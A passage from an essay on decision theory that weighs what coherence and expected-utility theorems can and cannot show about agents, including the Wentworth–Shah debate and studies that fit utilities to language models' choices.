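The essay's first gamble avoids this problem. Someone who values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple can trade an apple for a coin flip that gives them an orange on heads or three plums on tails. Both results are worth more to them than the apple, so they should accept the trade no matter how likely heads is.

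Yudkowsky says that Dutch book arguments can stand in for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer, but the essay doesn't include that longer argument. The pizza and fruit arguments establish an order or exchange rates without using probabilities. To get probabilities, the essay uses coin weights, bets and Wald's theorem, all of which start with payoffs that have already been measured. Nothing in the essay derives both probabilities and utilities from avoiding dominated strategies.

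### Four conclusions people draw

People cite these theorems to measure someone's utilities, to say how someone ought to choose, to find out what someone believes, and to predict how an agent will come to behave, and each use needs different support.

A representation theorem is enough for an observer who wants to know how much more Robert values saving a ten-year-old than a seventy-year-old. If Robert finds saving the seventy-year-old for certain as good as a 20% chance of saving the ten-year-old, then the ten-year-old's life counts five times as much in his decisions. The observer has to assume that Robert believes the 20% figure and that his choices roughly satisfy the axioms, but doesn't have to show that reason requires the axioms.

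Telling Robert that he *ought* to maximise expected utility requires a reason. A dominance theorem provides one that is hard to reject, because a dominated budget gives up lives that he could have saved without making anyone else worse off. But this reason rules out only dominated budgets. To conclude that he ought to maximise expected utility, one must also defend completeness, continuity and some view about whether he may stick to a plan he no longer likes. A representation theorem leaves even more to defend, because one must justify all its axioms.

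An observer might instead try to infer Robert's beliefs. Suppose he spends money on a vaccine that will save 100 lives if there is an outbreak, rather than on equipment that will save 10 lives either way. If he values every life equally, he acts as if an outbreak has a probability of at least 10%. The complete class theorem and Savage's theorem both support inferences of this kind. But the observer has to assume state-independent utility, and calling that probability Robert's belief also requires an assumption about how his beliefs guide his choices (section 7).

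Finally, someone might predict that hospitals with tight budgets will come to spend money as if they had one price per life. Neither kind of theorem is enough to support this prediction, because neither concerns how agents change. The prediction also needs a process that finds and removes waste, such as competition or an auditor. Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. As Yudkowsky points out, he might find it taboo to put a price on a life and simply adjust the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else.

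### Will pressure make agents consistent?

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists conditions for an agent to become more consistent without outside help. The agent must be able to notice the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is spread over many preferences, and must be able to alter its own preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth preventing, and they must motivate the agent to change. An outsider with power over the agent, such as its creator, could make the change instead.

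Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards consistency, but that it may often be too weak to matter. She guesses that a creature indifferent to giving anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. So she expects agents with ordinary preferences to keep roughly the same aims and pursue them with less waste. This guess about how agents change seems plausible, but no dominance theorem implies it.

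Wentworth wants to know in what sense a bacterium resembles an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. He expects the theorems to yield useful predictions about systems that selection has made efficient. His examples include biological cells, which presumably don't waste energy. On his approach, a system prefers X to Y if it spends resources to get X instead of Y, and an observer infers its probabilities from such trade-offs. He compares this to inferring the probabilities of future share prices from option prices, though section 7 showed that option prices also reflect how much traders value money in each state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is little help here, because it starts from known probabilities and a bacterium isn't given any.

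Selection can also favour weights that match how often each situation occurs, whereas avoiding dominance requires only that *some* weights fit the behaviour. Suppose a bacterium can prepare to digest only one of two sugars, and it prepares for the one that appears on one day in ten. Its strategy isn't dominated, because it does better than its rivals on that day, but it will probably grow more slowly than bacteria that prepare for the common sugar.

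Wentworth himself names several problems with the known theorems, including internal state. He points out that even an idealised market, which wastes nothing, doesn't generally behave like a single expected utility maximiser. This can happen, for example, in a shared flat where Ann spends all her money on apples and Bob spends all of his on oranges.

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Ann has | Bob has | The flat buys |
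|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $2 | $1 | $16 | $2 | 8 apples, 2 oranges |
| Case 2 | $1 | $2 | $2 | $16 | 2 apples, 8 oranges |

The flat spends $18 in each case, though it could have bought the basket from the other case for $12. No single buyer who always wants more of both fruits would make both purchases, but neither Ann nor Bob wastes any money. An observer who sees only the shopping doesn't know which of them had the cash.

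This example treats the two cases separately. If both cases were going to happen, the fruit wouldn't spoil, and the flatmates could lend each other money, they could buy the same 10 apples and 10 oranges for $24 instead of $36. So a group like this may still follow a dominated plan across several decisions, much as Wentworth and Lorell later argued about incomplete preferences (section 8).

The theorems Wentworth discusses also don't allow for information that the observer lacks. A bookmaker who gets a call from the stables may sensibly raise the price of a ticket from 50 to 70 cents for no reason that anyone else can see. The theorems assume, too, that there are resources the system wants more of. Wentworth thinks agents with a large effect on the world will usually want resources, but he accepts that this requires a separate argument.

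He concludes that the real coherence theorem has yet to be discovered, and that the best reason to believe in expected utility is that so many different results support it. Yudkowsky says much the same in his essay. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the results share some premises. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Wald all assume that the agent can compare any two outcomes, so their agreement is no evidence about agents that can't.

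Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises the more basic objection that, without assumptions about resources or preferences, any behaviour fits some utility function. As AI Impacts summarises it, an agent could have a utility function that rates whatever actually happened above every alternative. Someone who pays a penny to swap pizzas in a circle maximises utility if that series of swaps is what they value most. Shah likes coherence arguments and uses them in his own decisions, but he objects to the abstract argument that a future AI system will be dangerous simply because it is intelligent and therefore coherent.

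Wentworth replied that it is "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalised in this way. One reason he gave is that we often know what a system would have done in other circumstances. If the pizza buyer starts and ends with mushroom pizza, a penny poorer, that fits a utility function on which mushroom pizza without the penny is the best outcome. But if the buyer would also choose mushroom pizza with the penny over mushroom pizza without it, no utility function over pizza and money fits both choices.

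Shah agreed that the claim has content when we know what the agent would do in other circumstances, but asked how we could learn this from an abstract argument about AI. However many such circumstances we know about, if outcomes may include the agent's own moves, we can fit a utility function to any fixed pattern of behaviour. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. Knowing what the agent would have done is therefore useful only once the observer has decided which features of a history may count as outcomes.

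Shah and Wentworth largely agreed by the end of their exchange. Shah accepted that the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system, and Wentworth accepted that Shah had been criticising a more abstract argument. Shah's objection defeats a prediction based only on calling a system "coherent", but it does little to weaken a prediction about bacteria that are short of sugar.

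Arbital instead claims that an AI system will probably look to us as if it has a utility function and probabilities if the process that made it powerful also removed every self-defeating behaviour that humans can detect. But people see only the choices the system faces. The minmax agent in section 5 looked like an expected utility maximiser in each of two problems, although no single prior fitted both.

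### Stated and unstated chances in language models

Researchers can offer a language model some options with stated chances and others without, and compare its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each option, using a statistical model in which utilities vary randomly from answer to answer. The more consistently a language model picks one option over another, the larger the fitted gap between their utilities tends to be. The scale therefore comes from the consistency of the answers, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from lotteries.

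Some options were lotteries with stated chances, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others were "implicit lotteries", uncertain events such as an election, described without percentages. For both kinds, Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of the lottery with the expected utility of its outcomes. The gap tended to be smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation between score and gap was −67.6% for implicit lotteries and, in the conference version of the paper, −87.4% for lotteries with stated chances. These correlations describe a trend across models, so they don't show which kind of lottery had the larger gap.

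In one example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the expected utility over the individual candidates. Calculating that expected utility requires a probability for each candidate, given that a Democrat wins. The researchers write that the model deduces these likelihoods internally, but the calculation needs actual numbers. If the numbers came from asking the model, the match would show that its stated beliefs agree with its preferences. The match would show much less if someone chose the numbers to fit, because if two candidates have utilities of 2 and 6, for example, some probability produces any value in between. The calculation is also an instance of Jeffrey's formula from section 7, and preferences that obey that formula usually fit more than one set of probabilities.

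The experiment can't reveal incomplete preferences directly, because the models aren't allowed to decline to choose. In an appendix, GPT-4o picks whichever option comes first when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but has a definite preference when the money is $1,000 or $10,000. The researchers interpret picking the first option as indifference. Offering $3,100 instead would test this, just as adding an apple to the mule's hay does in section 8. The models also lose nothing by their answers, so the experiment tests whether a utility function fits their preferences, not whether they avoid losses.

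Other researchers have put a number on the unstated chance. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), a model chooses between a stated percentage chance of $100 and a chance of the same prize described in words. The percentage at which the model switches is the number assigned to the phrase, as in Anscombe and Aumann's comparison with a wheel (section 6). That number shows how the model interprets the phrase, which may differ from how likely it thinks some event is.

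In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), each model answers 324 questions based on three prospects. Some questions state the outcomes and their probabilities, while others instead show 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same distributions. The two formats may still give a model different information. For instance, a payoff with a 5% chance will be missing from 36% of histories with 20 draws. So a model that chooses differently in the two formats may have estimated different chances, even if it treats known and unknown chances alike.

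*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studied how well one can infer a model's probabilities and utilities from such choices, using simulated agents whose beliefs and utilities were known. The agents choose at random but favour options with higher expected utility, and a parameter α controls how strongly. At α = 0, they are equally likely to choose any option. At α = 10, an agent choosing between expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4 picks the better option 88% of the time.

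Helzner could estimate α precisely from choices without stated chances, but learned little about beliefs or utilities, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Adding choices with stated chances helps in principle, since they reveal utilities without involving beliefs (section 2). But with a realistic number of choices, they narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1% compared with the same number of choices without stated chances. Lotteries designed for the purpose might do better, but Helzner leaves that to future work.

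He also tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. Each model assessed insurance claims and chose between bets on Ellsberg-style urns. He varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found a clear pattern in α in two of the four combinations of model and task. He warns against using the results to rank the two models by rationality or to test whether they dislike unknown odds.
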